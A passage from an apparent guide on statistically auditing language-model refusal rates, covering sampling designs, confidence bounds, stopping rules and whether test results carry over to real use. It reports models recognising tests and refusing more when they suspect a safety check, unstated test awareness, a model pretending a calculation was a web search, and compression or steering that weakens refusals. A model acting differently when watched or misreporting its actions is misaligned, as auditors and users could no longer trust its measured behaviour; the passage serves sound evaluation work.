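| Claim about a wider set of items, ρ = 0.5 | About 393 | 0.76% |
| Claim about a wider set of items, no assumption about ρ | 200 | 1.5% |
| The same, with 20 contexts shared by all items | 20 | 13.9% |

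The last figure is the worst case, in which a bad context makes the model fail on everything. The true risk is probably much lower for most models. But the auditor in that row has seen only 20 contexts and can't rule out that one context in ten removes the model's refusals. Drawing fresh contexts for each item takes little extra work when software fills in the template, though people will have more combinations to label.

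### More contexts or more repeats

Suppose 1 percent of the contexts in the frame always make the model fail, and the rest never do. An auditor who draws 50 contexts at random misses all the bad ones with probability 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. With 300 contexts, the probability is about 5 percent. Testing each of the original 50 contexts 100 times would still leave about a 60 percent chance of missing all the bad ones, because repeats can't reveal a context the auditor never drew.

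Repeats help a little when a bad context causes failure only some of the time. Here are three ways to spend 300 responses, with the chance of seeing no failure:

| Plan | Bad contexts always fail | Bad contexts fail half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 contexts, 1 response each | 5% | 22% |
| 100 contexts, 3 responses each | 37% | 42% |
| 50 contexts, 6 responses each | 61% | 61% |

For a fixed number of responses, sampling one response per context always gives the best chance of seeing at least one failure. Each new context is another chance to draw one that produces failures, whereas a second response in the same context may only repeat a failure already found.

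Random draws are inefficient if the auditor already suspects that the model fails in a rare kind of context. Suppose the model works alone with tools in 1 percent of the contexts in the frame. A random sample of 300 contexts will include about three of these. The auditor can instead use stratified sampling, drawing 300 contexts from that group and another 300 from the rest. If the 300 from the small group show no failures, the failure rate in that group is below about 1 percent. Random sampling from the whole frame would take about 30,000 draws to show the same thing. Any overall rate has to weight each group by its share of the frame, or the rare group will count far too heavily.

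An auditor can test every context in a small frame, such as the 144 in the six-factor design described earlier. This leaves no chance of missing a bad context within the frame, but 144 contexts cover very little of what operators write.

### Intervals when some responses fail

Once failures appear, the auditor can estimate the rate and put an interval around it. The most familiar method is based on the normal distribution. Miller recommends it for large tests:

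standard error = √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n), interval = p̂ ± 1.96 × standard error

Here p̂ is the measured failure rate. The method works well when there are many failures and many refusals. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0, which would mean the model certainly never fails. With only a few failures, the lower end can fall below zero.

The Wilson interval fixes both problems. It contains every rate p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that p itself would produce instead of the measured one:

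limits = [p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would occur 2.5 percent of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which that number or more would. For 300 independent trials, the three methods give:

| Failures | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
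|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.26% | 0% to 1.22% |
| 2 | −0.25% to 1.59% | 0.18% to 2.40% | 0.08% to 2.39% |
| 30 | 6.6% to 13.4% | 7.1% to 13.9% | 6.8% to 14.0% |

The upper limit for zero failures is higher than the 0.99 percent calculated earlier, because these intervals allow for 2.5 percent error at each end instead of 5 percent at the top. An auditor who only wants to claim that the failure rate is below some value can use the one-sided limit, but should choose it before seeing the results.

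Clopper-Pearson intervals are better for claiming that a rate is below some limit, because they include the true rate at least 95 percent of the time whatever that rate is, though this usually makes them somewhat wider than necessary. Wilson intervals include the true rate about 95 percent of the time on average, but can do so less often for particular rates, especially very low ones. After 300 trials with no failures, the one-sided Wilson upper bound is 0.89 percent, but a model with that failure rate would get through 300 trials without a failure nearly 7 percent of the time, which is more than the 5 percent a 95 percent bound should allow. Wilson intervals are fine for a table that compares the rates of several kinds of prompt.

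#### Clustered standard errors

All three methods assume independent trials. Miller explains how to relax this assumption with clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data in groups. If every item has the same number of responses, the calculation is simple. The auditor takes the failure rate of each item and computes

clustered standard error = (standard deviation of the items' rates) / √(number of items)

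Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three capability tests, using Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one (1.34 points instead of 0.44). On RACE-H, also a reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. MGSM is the closest of the three to an audit with variants, because it has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Its clustered error was 1.88 times as large, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, includes clustered errors for repeated answers, so the auditor doesn't have to program the formula.

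Suppose the audit of 12,000 responses had found 48 failures, 24 on each of two items. The failure rate would be 0.4 percent, with an ordinary standard error of 0.06 percentage points and a clustered one of 0.28 points. The clustered interval would run from −0.15 to 0.95 percent, and its impossible negative lower end suggests that the method is unreliable in this case. Clustered errors need a fair number of independent groups with some failures, and only two items had any.

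A rough remedy is to convert the result to effective trials before computing the interval. The clustered variance is about 24 times the ordinary one, so 48 failures in 12,000 responses carry about as much information as two failures in 500 independent trials. The Clopper-Pearson interval for two failures in 500 is about 0.05 to 1.4 percent. The conversion doesn't work when there are no failures, because the clustered standard error is also zero.

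Clustering by item also doesn't account for contexts that several items share. The formula assumes that responses to different items are independent, and a bad shared context breaks that assumption.

#### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical model can include both kinds of grouping. It extends the logistic equation from the discussion of context:

log odds of failure = b + uᵢ + wᵥ

Here uᵢ is how much item i raises or lowers the log odds, and wᵥ is the same quantity for context v. The model treats the u values as draws from one bell curve and the w values as draws from another, and estimates the width of each curve. The estimate for an item with only three responses then also uses data from the other items, which statisticians call partial pooling. If the item fails once in three tries while most items never fail, the model estimates a failure rate well below 33 percent, and the estimate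 moves closer to the raw rate as the item gets more responses.

In the Bayesian version, the auditor also supplies a prior, a distribution of how plausible each value is before the test. Järviniemi and colleagues used an uninformative prior and calculated 95 percent intervals for their effects with HiBayES, a software package for these models. With more than 600,000 samples, about a fifth of which showed the behaviour, the prior probably made little difference.

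When an audit finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate depends heavily on the prior. For 300 independent trials without failure, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an upper bound of 0.99 percent. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 and lowers the bound to 0.64 percent. A hierarchical model also needs priors for the widths of the two curves, and observing no failures provides little information about either width. An auditor who uses a hierarchical model should report how the bound changes under several reasonable priors, alongside the simple count of items and contexts.

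NIST used a related method, generalized linear mixed models, on results from 22 models and three capability benchmarks. The mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to simple averages, but with narrower intervals because they rely on more assumptions about the data, some of which the auditor can check. For a refusal audit, they are most useful when there are dozens of failures across many items and the auditor wants to know where the failures come from. If there are no failures or only a handful, the exact bound on independent trials is easier to defend.

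### Dividing the budget

The variance of the measured failure rate shows where more data would help. If every item has its own random variants, it is approximately

variance = A/N + B/(N × M) + C/(N × M × K)

N is the number of items, M the number of variants per item and K the number of responses per variant. A is the variance between items, B the variance between variants of the same item, and C the variance between repeats of the same prompt. Adding items reduces how much all three variances contribute to the estimate's error, adding variants reduces the contributions of B and C, and adding repeats reduces only the contribution of C. If all items share the same M contexts, part of B's contribution falls only as M increases, so adding items eventually stops helping.

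Repeated samples quickly lose their value. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. He also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if it previously did so 60 percent of the time, and always gets it wrong if it was previously right 40 percent of the time. In his example, this triples the variance between questions. Lowering the temperature also changes the behaviour the auditor set out to measure.

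The best split between questions and repeats depends on the model and the task. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83 percent. On questions about simple tables, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. On questions about logical validity, it was the other way round. Adding questions would help more with the first task, and adding repeats would help more with the second.

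Items usually cost more than responses, because people have to write them and decide the right answer. Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of responses per item that gives the lowest variance for a fixed budget:

m = √( (cost of a new item / cost of a response) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

If a new item costs 50 times as much as a response, the best number of responses per item is about 21 when ρ = 0.1 and about seven when ρ = 0.5. Each response should come from a different variant. The audit of 12,000 responses would lower its assumption-free bound from 1.5 to 0.5 percent, with the same number of responses, if it dropped the repeats and tested 600 items in 20 variants each.

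The auditor still needs to repeat some prompts to tell the effects of wording from chance. Sending a random tenth of the prompts five times each is often enough to estimate the chance variation, and the rest can be sent once.

An audit that compares two versions of a model needs about 2,300 independent prompts per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 percent. Sending both versions the same prompts usually reduces this number, because the versions tend to fail on the same prompts. For capability tests, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 questions under fairly typical conditions, even when both models answer the same questions. With 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

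### When to stop

An auditor who looks at results during the test may be tempted to stop when they look good. A model that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the auditor starts a fresh set of 300 after each unsuccessful run and reports only the clean one, the risk of error rises to about 22 percent within five runs and approaches 100 percent with more.

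Stopping early is harmless if the reason has nothing to do with the results. An auditor who planned 3,000 trials and loses access after 1,000 clean ones can report a bound of 0.3 percent. Access can end early, as it did when SecureBio got four days with OpenAI's model instead of the agreed five. The auditor should run the prompts in random order, so that the completed trials are still a random sample of the frame. If the software works through one topic at a time, stopping early will leave some topics untested.

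The auditor may also want to check the results at fixed points, for instance to end a test that is clearly failing. The simplest safe method is to divide the 5 percent error between the checks. With three planned checks, each uses a bound with 1.67 percent error, and 300 clean trials support a claim of about 1.4 percent instead of 1 percent. No correction is needed if the auditor stops early only when there have already been too many failures to support the claim, because stopping then can't help the model pass.

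### Many subgroups

Readers often want separate results for topics, languages or kinds of context, but each subgroup has a smaller sample. If the 200 items cover 20 topics equally, each topic has ten items and 600 responses. If none of those responses is a failure, the assumption-free upper bound on the topic's failure rate is 26 percent. The bound is 1.5 percent if the claim covers only the ten items tested, with 20 fresh variants each. A model can therefore have an overall failure rate below 1.5 percent and still fail often on one topic, so an auditor who cares particularly about one topic needs to give it many more items.

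Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 topics for an unusually high failure rate, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each test, the chance of at least one is about 64 percent when the tests are independent. The standard precaution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by 20 and so allows 0.25 percent for each topic. The correction also applies to upper bounds. For all 20 bounds to hold together with 95 percent confidence, the assumption-free bound per topic rises from 26 to 45 percent.

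Partial pooling gives more useful estimates when there are some failures, because it pulls extreme results from small groups towards the average. But it can hide a topic that really is different, particularly one with few items. The auditor can choose two or three subgroups in advance, give each enough items for its own bound, and describe the other breakdowns as exploratory.

### Fixing the plan in advance

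Any of these choices can make a result look better if the auditor makes it after seeing the responses. Preregistration is best practice according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. In preregistration, the evaluator writes down and approves the experiments and drafts the report of results before gaining access to the model. The guidance also recommends running several trials per item, using power analysis to choose the number of items, and reporting intervals around every result.

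That guidance doesn't cover automated refusal testing, and one piece of its advice would work badly in a refusal audit. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the items to tune the test and 20 to 30 percent for the final result, though it says the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. With 200 items, this leaves 40 to 60 for the final test, where a result with no failures would give an assumption-free upper bound on the failure rate of between 5 and 7 percent. An auditor of refusals should reverse the shares, since adjusting a template and a judge takes far fewer items than bounding a rare failure.

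NIST's own guidance is also mostly about capability tests. NIST published the AI 800-3 report in February 2026. Its companion, AI 800-2, covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks. NIST announced AI 800-2 in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as an initial public draft open for comment until 31 March, and the international network's guidance still linked to that draft in July. Both documents are voluntary. The NIST centre responsible has since changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In November, the centre released another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

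The plan for a refusal audit should specify the frame and its weights, the numbers of items, variants and repeats, and the random seed or other procedure for the draws. It should also define a failure, name the judge, and give the rule for invalid responses, since dropping a few hundred garbled replies changes n and what the sample represents. It should include the formula for the bound, with any assumed correlation and its source. If a problem such as a faulty template arises during the test, the auditor can correct it and report the results with and without the affected prompts.

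## When sampled variation is evidence about real use

A bound on the failure rate applies to the prompts in the sampling frame and to the system that answered them. Readers of an audit usually care about other prompts, which other people will send to a product that may have changed since the test. To reach a conclusion about those, the auditor needs an argument. It starts from the test result, that the model refused nearly every harmful request in a random sample of variants, and adds four premises:

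1. The sampling frame resembles the use that the claim is about.
2. The developer did not train the model on the sampled prompts or on close relatives of them.
3. The system that the auditor tested is the one people use.
4. The model does not behave differently because it suspects a test.

The conclusion is that the model will refuse about as consistently in use as it did in the test.

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power call a structured argument of this kind a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise an AI safety case that puts evidence directly under a claim without reasoning to connect the two. An audit that goes straight from a refusal rate to a claim about use makes the same mistake. Doubts about the premises also add up, so an auditor who is 90 percent sure of each one should be only about 66 percent sure that all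 four hold, if the doubts are unrelated.

### Where the prompts come from

An auditor can build a frame from records of real use, from scenarios that experts write, or from prompts that a model writes.

| Source | What it covers well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Ordinary requests, in their real proportions | Rare requests, and uses that begin with the new model |
| Expert scenarios | Dangerous requests that few people send | How common each request is |
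| Model-written prompts | Many combinations of wording and context, at low cost | Whatever the model writes badly or refuses to write |

The best evidence on usage records comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including nine kinds of prohibited content. When the rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time. Predictions from OpenAI's usual test prompts, real prompts chosen because they had made models misbehave, were right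 54 percent of the time.

That comparison rests on few cases, probably no more than 27 (nine kinds of content over three releases). For GPT-5.4, the method also did no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. Still, the result suggests that prompts chosen for their difficulty are a poor guide to how common failures will be.

Usage records are limited because they describe how people used an earlier model. People may ask a more capable model for different things, or give it tools that didn't exist before. Harmful requests are also rare in ordinary use. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a request the model should refuse, 100,000 conversations provide only about 100 test items, and the most dangerous requests may not appear at all.

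The auditor can address some of this by limiting the claim to what the sampling frame covers. A claim about "requests like those that customers sent in March" is less impressive than one about "harmful requests", but the records can support it. The auditor can use expert-written scenarios to cover rare, dangerous requests and report their failure rate separately, since nobody knows how often real users would send such requests.

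Outside auditors often can't get usage records, so Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private records, and 64 percent of the time they correctly predicted which of two models would do better. This is good enough for a rough estimate of failures in ordinary chat. WildChat doesn't cover models that work alone with tools, so these results don't apply to them.

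Model-written frames can have gaps that are easy to overlook. For *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) tried to have a language model write harmful test prompts, but the standard version kept refusing, even when told the prompts were for research, so they had to use a version with weakened refusals. An auditor who collected only what the standard model agreed to write would have had few of the worst requests. Auditors can find these gaps by recording which topics the generator refuses to write about.

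The auditor can also ask the company that runs the product for simple counts, such as the languages people use, the length of conversations and the share that involve tools. Suppose long conversations make up 5 percent of the frame but 40 percent of real use, and the model fails on 4 percent of harmful requests in long conversations and 0.5 percent in short ones. The frame gives an average failure rate of about 0.7 percent. Weighting by real use raises it to 1.9 percent.

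### Prompts the developer may have trained on

The second premise, taken strictly, is almost always false. Developers teach models to refuse by training them on harmful requests, and a request for a stolen password can be worded in only a limited number of ways, so some of the training prompts will resemble the auditor's.

This resemblance is a problem only if the model has learned to refuse the particular prompts in a well-known test, rather than that kind of request wherever it appears. The auditor can check this by comparing the model's failure rates on public items and on new ones covering the same topics. If a model fails on 0.2 percent of the public items and 3 percent of the new ones, only the second figure is a reasonable guide to real use. Raters should first check that the new items are about as blatant as the public ones, because subtler requests are harder to refuse. Resemblance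 to a published test can also raise the failure rate, as in the insider-trading experiments, where some models misbehaved most when the scenario was close to its published form.

Auditors use private and fresh variants to keep test prompts out of training. A private variant is one the auditor has never published, though it may not stay private for long because the developer of a hosted model receives every prompt the auditor sends. A fresh variant is one the auditor generates after the developer has fixed the model version, so the model can't have trained on it. To make this easy to verify, the auditor can record the version's identifier before choosing the random seed for the variants.

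Fresh variants can still closely resemble prompts in the training data. If the auditor has published the generator and its instructions, the developer could have used them to produce thousands of similar prompts for training. The auditor can reduce this risk by keeping the instructions private until after the test.

Even a model that has seen nothing like the test prompts may have learned what tests generally look like. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) trained models from three families on about 106 million tokens of documents describing seven typical features of evaluations. The trained models scored safer on five safety benchmarks, although the documents described tests instead of reproducing their prompts. Training data from the open internet will include research papers with such descriptions, and using private or fresh prompt variants doesn't prevent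 that.

#### When one model family writes every variant

In the UK AI Security Institute's case study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the users' messages and the tool outputs in every scenario, even when it was also the model being tested. This makes two problems more likely. Developers often train models on text that their earlier models wrote, so variants written by a model from the same family may resemble the tested model's training data even when they are new. The variants also share that family's habits of phrasing. If the family rarely writes in fragments or mixes two languages, a sample of any size will contain few such prompts.

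To check whether failure rates depend on who writes the variants, the auditor can have models from at least two developers and a group of people each write variants of the same items, then compare the rates by writer. Suppose the failure rate is 0.5 percent on both models' variants and 4 percent on the human-written ones. Averaging these rates would hide the difference, and a claim about human users has to use the 4 percent rate.

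### The system that people use

A chat product consists of a particular version of a model, a system prompt, filters, and software that controls how much of a long conversation reaches the model. A test that differs from the product in any of these may give a different refusal rate. A failure rate measured without the product's filters will probably be higher than the product's actual rate, while one measured with them will probably be too low for business customers who use the model without the same filters.

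OpenAI had this problem with its own product. The largest error in its forecasts for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues found that most of their largest errors came from differences between the test software and the live product, more than from changes in what users asked. If the two systems had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

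Auditors who test before release often get a version that few people will use. Souly and colleagues tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, but used another version of Opus 4.5 for one comparison because the snapshot was unavailable. They expected the result to carry over because the two versions had behaved very similarly in related tests. That assumption is reasonable, but an auditor should test it on refusals before relying on it.

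#### What context compression did to refusals

Nguyen and Lin's study shows how much difference context handling can make. Long prompts are expensive to process, so some systems use an encoder, a separate program that turns the text into a much shorter set of numbers for the model to read. Nguyen and Lin put harmful requests to four small models, first as ordinary text and then in compressed form. The percentages refused before and after compression were:

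| Model | Their own prompts | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 → 36.5 | 84.0 → 47.5 | 93.5 → 70.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 97.4 → 85.9 | 99.0 → 77.0 | 99.6 → 91.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 62.8 → 10.9 | 57.5 → 16.5 | 62.7 → 20.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 → 9.0 | 28.5 → 23.5 | 42.9 → 31.5 |

Refusals fell in all 12 comparisons, probably because developers train these encoders to preserve a text's meaning but not its effect on refusals. In the two models whose internal activity Nguyen and Lin examined, compressed harmful requests looked much like requests that the model doesn't refuse. When Nguyen and Lin added an artificial refusal signal to the compressed text, refusals rose again, which suggests that the models could still refuse.

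The models almost never refused harmless prompts, with or without compression, so a company that checked its compression software only on ordinary questions would have seen no sign of a problem.

The size of the drop probably doesn't carry over to most products. Nguyen and Lin compressed the whole request, whereas these systems normally compress a long document and leave the user's question as text. The models they tested are also small and fairly old, and another model labelled the refusals. But the results are strong enough that an auditor should test long conversations in the form the product handles them.

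Routine changes other than compression can also affect refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that adjusting models' internal activity to make them answer in JSON lowered every tested model's refusal rate on harmful requests.

#### Later updates

A sceptic could say that all this makes audits pointless, because companies change their products constantly and the tested system will soon be gone. OpenAI's records provide some support for that view. For the median kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did between successive models. System prompt changes during a model's use may explain part of the variation within that period.

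An audit can be accurate for a particular system at a particular time, and somebody can keep it up to date. Feakins and colleagues point out that in older safety-critical industries, a safety case lasts from the start of development until the system goes out of service. For refusals, the auditor can record the model version, system prompt, filters and method of shortening conversations, then send a fixed set of prompts to both the test system and the public product. The company can resend them after each update. A few dozen prompts are enough to detect a drop in refusals as large as the one in Llama 3.1, where 30 harmful prompts would draw about 29 refusals before compression and 11 after it, but detecting smaller changes takes far more prompts.

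### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be under test. If it makes the model more cautious, the audit will underestimate the failure rate in real use.

Souly and colleagues searched their transcripts for any mention of a possible test. For Opus 4.5 Preview, they found one in 12.7 percent of cases without reasoning and 17.1 percent with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 percent. They found none for GPT-5, but they couldn't read its reasoning.

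The institute also measured how realistic its simulated workplace was. It took records of its own staff working with Claude Code and ran the same tasks through the simulation. Models then had to pick out the simulated record from a pair. Opus 4.5 Preview was the most accurate, at 62 percent, and most models did worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Sonnet 4.5 judged the simulation to be less like a test than Petri, the open-source tool it builds on, in 74 percent of comparisons.

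However, AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a short account of the same work, reports that models could still reliably distinguish the safety research scenarios from ordinary use when asked. The surroundings were realistic, but the tasks were unusually sensitive, and the models often gave this sensitivity as their reason.

Suspicion of being tested may distort a refusal audit very little if it comes from the task itself. If a model treats every request for instructions to build a weapon as a possible test, it will treat real users' requests the same way, and any effect on its refusals will appear in both the audit and real use. Suspicion triggered by features that only tests have is a more serious worry.

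Such features seem to be common. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort records into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. Some of these tests were private, so keeping prompts secret doesn't stop a model from recognising them as test prompts. The main giveaways were in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Records that began with real users' messages were much harder to tell from real use.

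#### Why stated suspicion doesn't show the effect

The institute's count includes passing mentions of a test, and the models often went on to do the task as if it were real. A model that mentions a test in 36 percent of cases may therefore not have changed its behaviour in any of them.

Comparing refusal rates with and without stated suspicion also doesn't establish how much suspicion itself affects refusal. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) collected 500 responses from Qwen 3 32B to each of 55 harmful prompts. The model refused 34.7 percent of the time when it mentioned no test, 42.6 percent when it suspected a test of its abilities, and 79.8 percent when it suspected a test of its safety. But a more alarming prompt may make the model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse. When every prompt counts equally, the gap between no suspicion and suspicion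 of a safety test shrinks from 45 to 35 points, so the mix of prompts explains some of it. Zhuang and Aranguri also chose the 55 prompts because they aroused the most suspicion.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also go unrecorded. In tests of Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear signs of suspicion in 5.1 percent of the model's full reasoning but only 2.6 percent of the summarised version, so an auditor who sees only summaries would miss about half. A model may even act on a suspicion it never writes down, and *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that monitoring the model's output would always miss this. A forum review, *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports this kind of behaviour in Claude Mythos.

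#### Experiments that change the suspicion

A better test changes how much the model suspects and keeps the request the same. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, did this with 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in English and five Indian languages. They put a short note before each prompt and compared the refusal rate with that for a plain introduction. Averaged over four open models and all six languages, refusals rose by these numbers of percentage points:

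| Note before the prompt | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The company logs responses to improve the product | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| The company logs responses and its AI safety team reviews them | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| This is a formal safety test (written as a configuration tag) | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| This is a formal safety test (written as a sentence) | 13.8 | 3.9 |

The plainest note raised refusals of harmful prompts in every combination of model and language. It affected harmless prompts much less, so it also made the models look better at telling the two apart. Youden's J, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, rose by about 10 points.

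This is good evidence that a model's belief that it is being tested can change its refusals, at least in these models, which had 24 to 72 billion parameters and answered without reasoning. It doesn't show how large the effect is in an ordinary audit, where nobody announces the test and the model may only half suspect it. Garg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which stated suspicion had little effect on behaviour.

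Researchers have also tried to remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested by changing its internal activity. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found neurons (small internal units) in QwQ-32B whose activity changed when the model wrote about being tested, and held them at their usual level. The model then almost stopped mentioning tests and refused less often.

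The missing statements of suspicion explained at most 4 to 10 percent of the drop in refusals over all the questions. About half of the drop came from these neurons' direct contribution to refusing, so unstated suspicion and other internal changes explained at most 39 to 47 percent. Refusals also fell on SORRY-Bench questions where the model mentioned no test before or after the change. On those questions, changing 30,000 of these neurons cut refusals from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, while changing random neurons cut them only to 54.5 percent.

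This experiment suggests that switching off a model's suspicion to get a realistic failure rate can also damage its refusals, which would make the measured rate too high. The same may be true of larger models. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, when Anthropic suppressed features related to suspicion in Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. That experiment measured misaligned behaviour in general, not refusals.

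#### What the auditor can check

An auditor with no access to the model's internals can still test whether audit records resemble real use by asking a separate model to sort a mixture of the two. If the separate model does little better than chance, the audited model probably has few cues that it is being audited, though a more capable model might notice more.

The other is Garg and colleagues' method, which sends the same items with and without a note announcing a test. A large difference shows that the model's refusals depend on information about its situation. A small difference is harder to interpret. If the model already detects that every prompt is a test, the note adds no information. If it already refuses 99 percent of the items, the rate can rise by at most one percentage point, so the auditor should include items that the model refuses only some of the time.

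### Two invented audits

A bank wants to know whether its chat assistant will refuse to give one customer's details to another. After a month-long pilot, it lets an auditor see 40,000 anonymised conversations, and staff find 1,200 in which someone asks for another person's details. The auditor draws 600 of these at random, each from a different customer, and has the assistant answer the request again. Two of the 600 responses are failures, which gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 1.05 percent on the failure rate.

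All four premises hold fairly well. Real customers wrote the prompts, and the claim covers only this kind of request to this assistant. The developer had fixed the model version before the pilot began. The auditor used the same system prompt, filters and conversation software as the live service, and the bank will resend 100 of the prompts after each update. When a separate model classified records as audit or live, it was right 52 percent of the time. The staff may have missed some requests, and customers may get more inventive after the pilot, but the claim is narrow enough to hold despite these gaps.

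The second audit covers a general chat app and is 100 times larger. The auditor tests 3,000 harmful items in 20 variants each and finds no failures in 60,000 responses. Even counting only one response per item, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent, about a tenth of the bank's.

The 0.1 percent bound is correct for the prompts and API the auditor tested, but it provides little evidence about the app. An older model from the same developer wrote every variant, following published instructions, and each variant is a single message in English. The auditor sent them through the developer's API, without the app's system prompt. The test also didn't include long conversations, which the app compresses. A separate model labelled 99 percent of the records as tests.

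Suppose the auditor then obtains 100 real conversations in which users made harmful requests after a long exchange, and runs them through the app itself. The model fails on nine, so the failure rate for such requests is probably between 4 and 16 percent. Another 60,000 prompts from the original frame would not have revealed this. The auditor still can't tell the developer what to fix, because the 100 conversations differ from the original test in content, who wrote them, which system handled them, and how much they look like a test.

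## Standards for a third-party claim about refusals

The developer of the chat app could truthfully announce that its model had no failures in 60,000 tests, and most readers would assume the tests covered the app. Rules meant to prevent this kind of misunderstanding require financial auditors to say what they examined and how much confidence readers can place in the conclusion.

### What auditors mean by assurance

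Assurance is the confidence that an independent examiner gives to people who can't check something for themselves. Accountants offer two levels of it. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to state a positive conclusion, for example that the accounts give a fair picture. Limited assurance takes less work, and the reviewer usually states a negative conclusion, that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. Neither is a guarantee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes that an audit rules out fraud and auditors promise much less.

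An auditor with 50,000 invoices to check usually reads only a sample. The tolerable error is the highest error rate at which the auditor would still accept the records. Sampling risk is the chance that the sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than reading every invoice would. The auditor may accept records that exceed the tolerable error or reject records that are well within it, just as a refusal test that allows no failures rejects many good models.

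An auditor of refusals can also set a tolerable failure rate before the test, draw prompts at random, and state the risk that the sample leads to a wrong conclusion. In a financial audit, if nobody can find an invoice that the auditor selected, the auditor normally counts it as an error, because otherwise a company could hide bad invoices by losing them. An auditor of refusals can likewise count responses that stay garbled or missing as errors.

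Other parts of the comparison with accounting do not hold. An accountant samples invoices from a complete list and can check that the list adds up to the total in the accounts, but nobody has a complete list of prompts. Each invoice also has a monetary value, so the accountant can set a tolerable total error and give large invoices a higher chance of selection. Failures to refuse have no common unit, and a simple count treats help with shoplifting the same as help with a nerve agent, so the model auditor needs a separate tolerable failure rate for each kind of request.

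Preparation for a model audit is also harder to judge than preparation for a financial audit. Financial auditors distinguish fraud from error, and a forged invoice is clearly fraud. Training a model on the kind of prompts that auditors send is more ambiguous, because developers also teach models to refuse by training them on harmful requests.

A 95 percent upper bound accounts only for sampling risk, so it doesn't provide 95 percent assurance. An assurance level is also supposed to cover other risks, such as the company supplying the wrong version of the model or the judge missing half the failures. Either error can make the bound wrong, however many prompts the auditor sent.

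### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models:

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, with reasoning and token scores; filters on or off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
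| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals; all safeguards removable; logs, incident records, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
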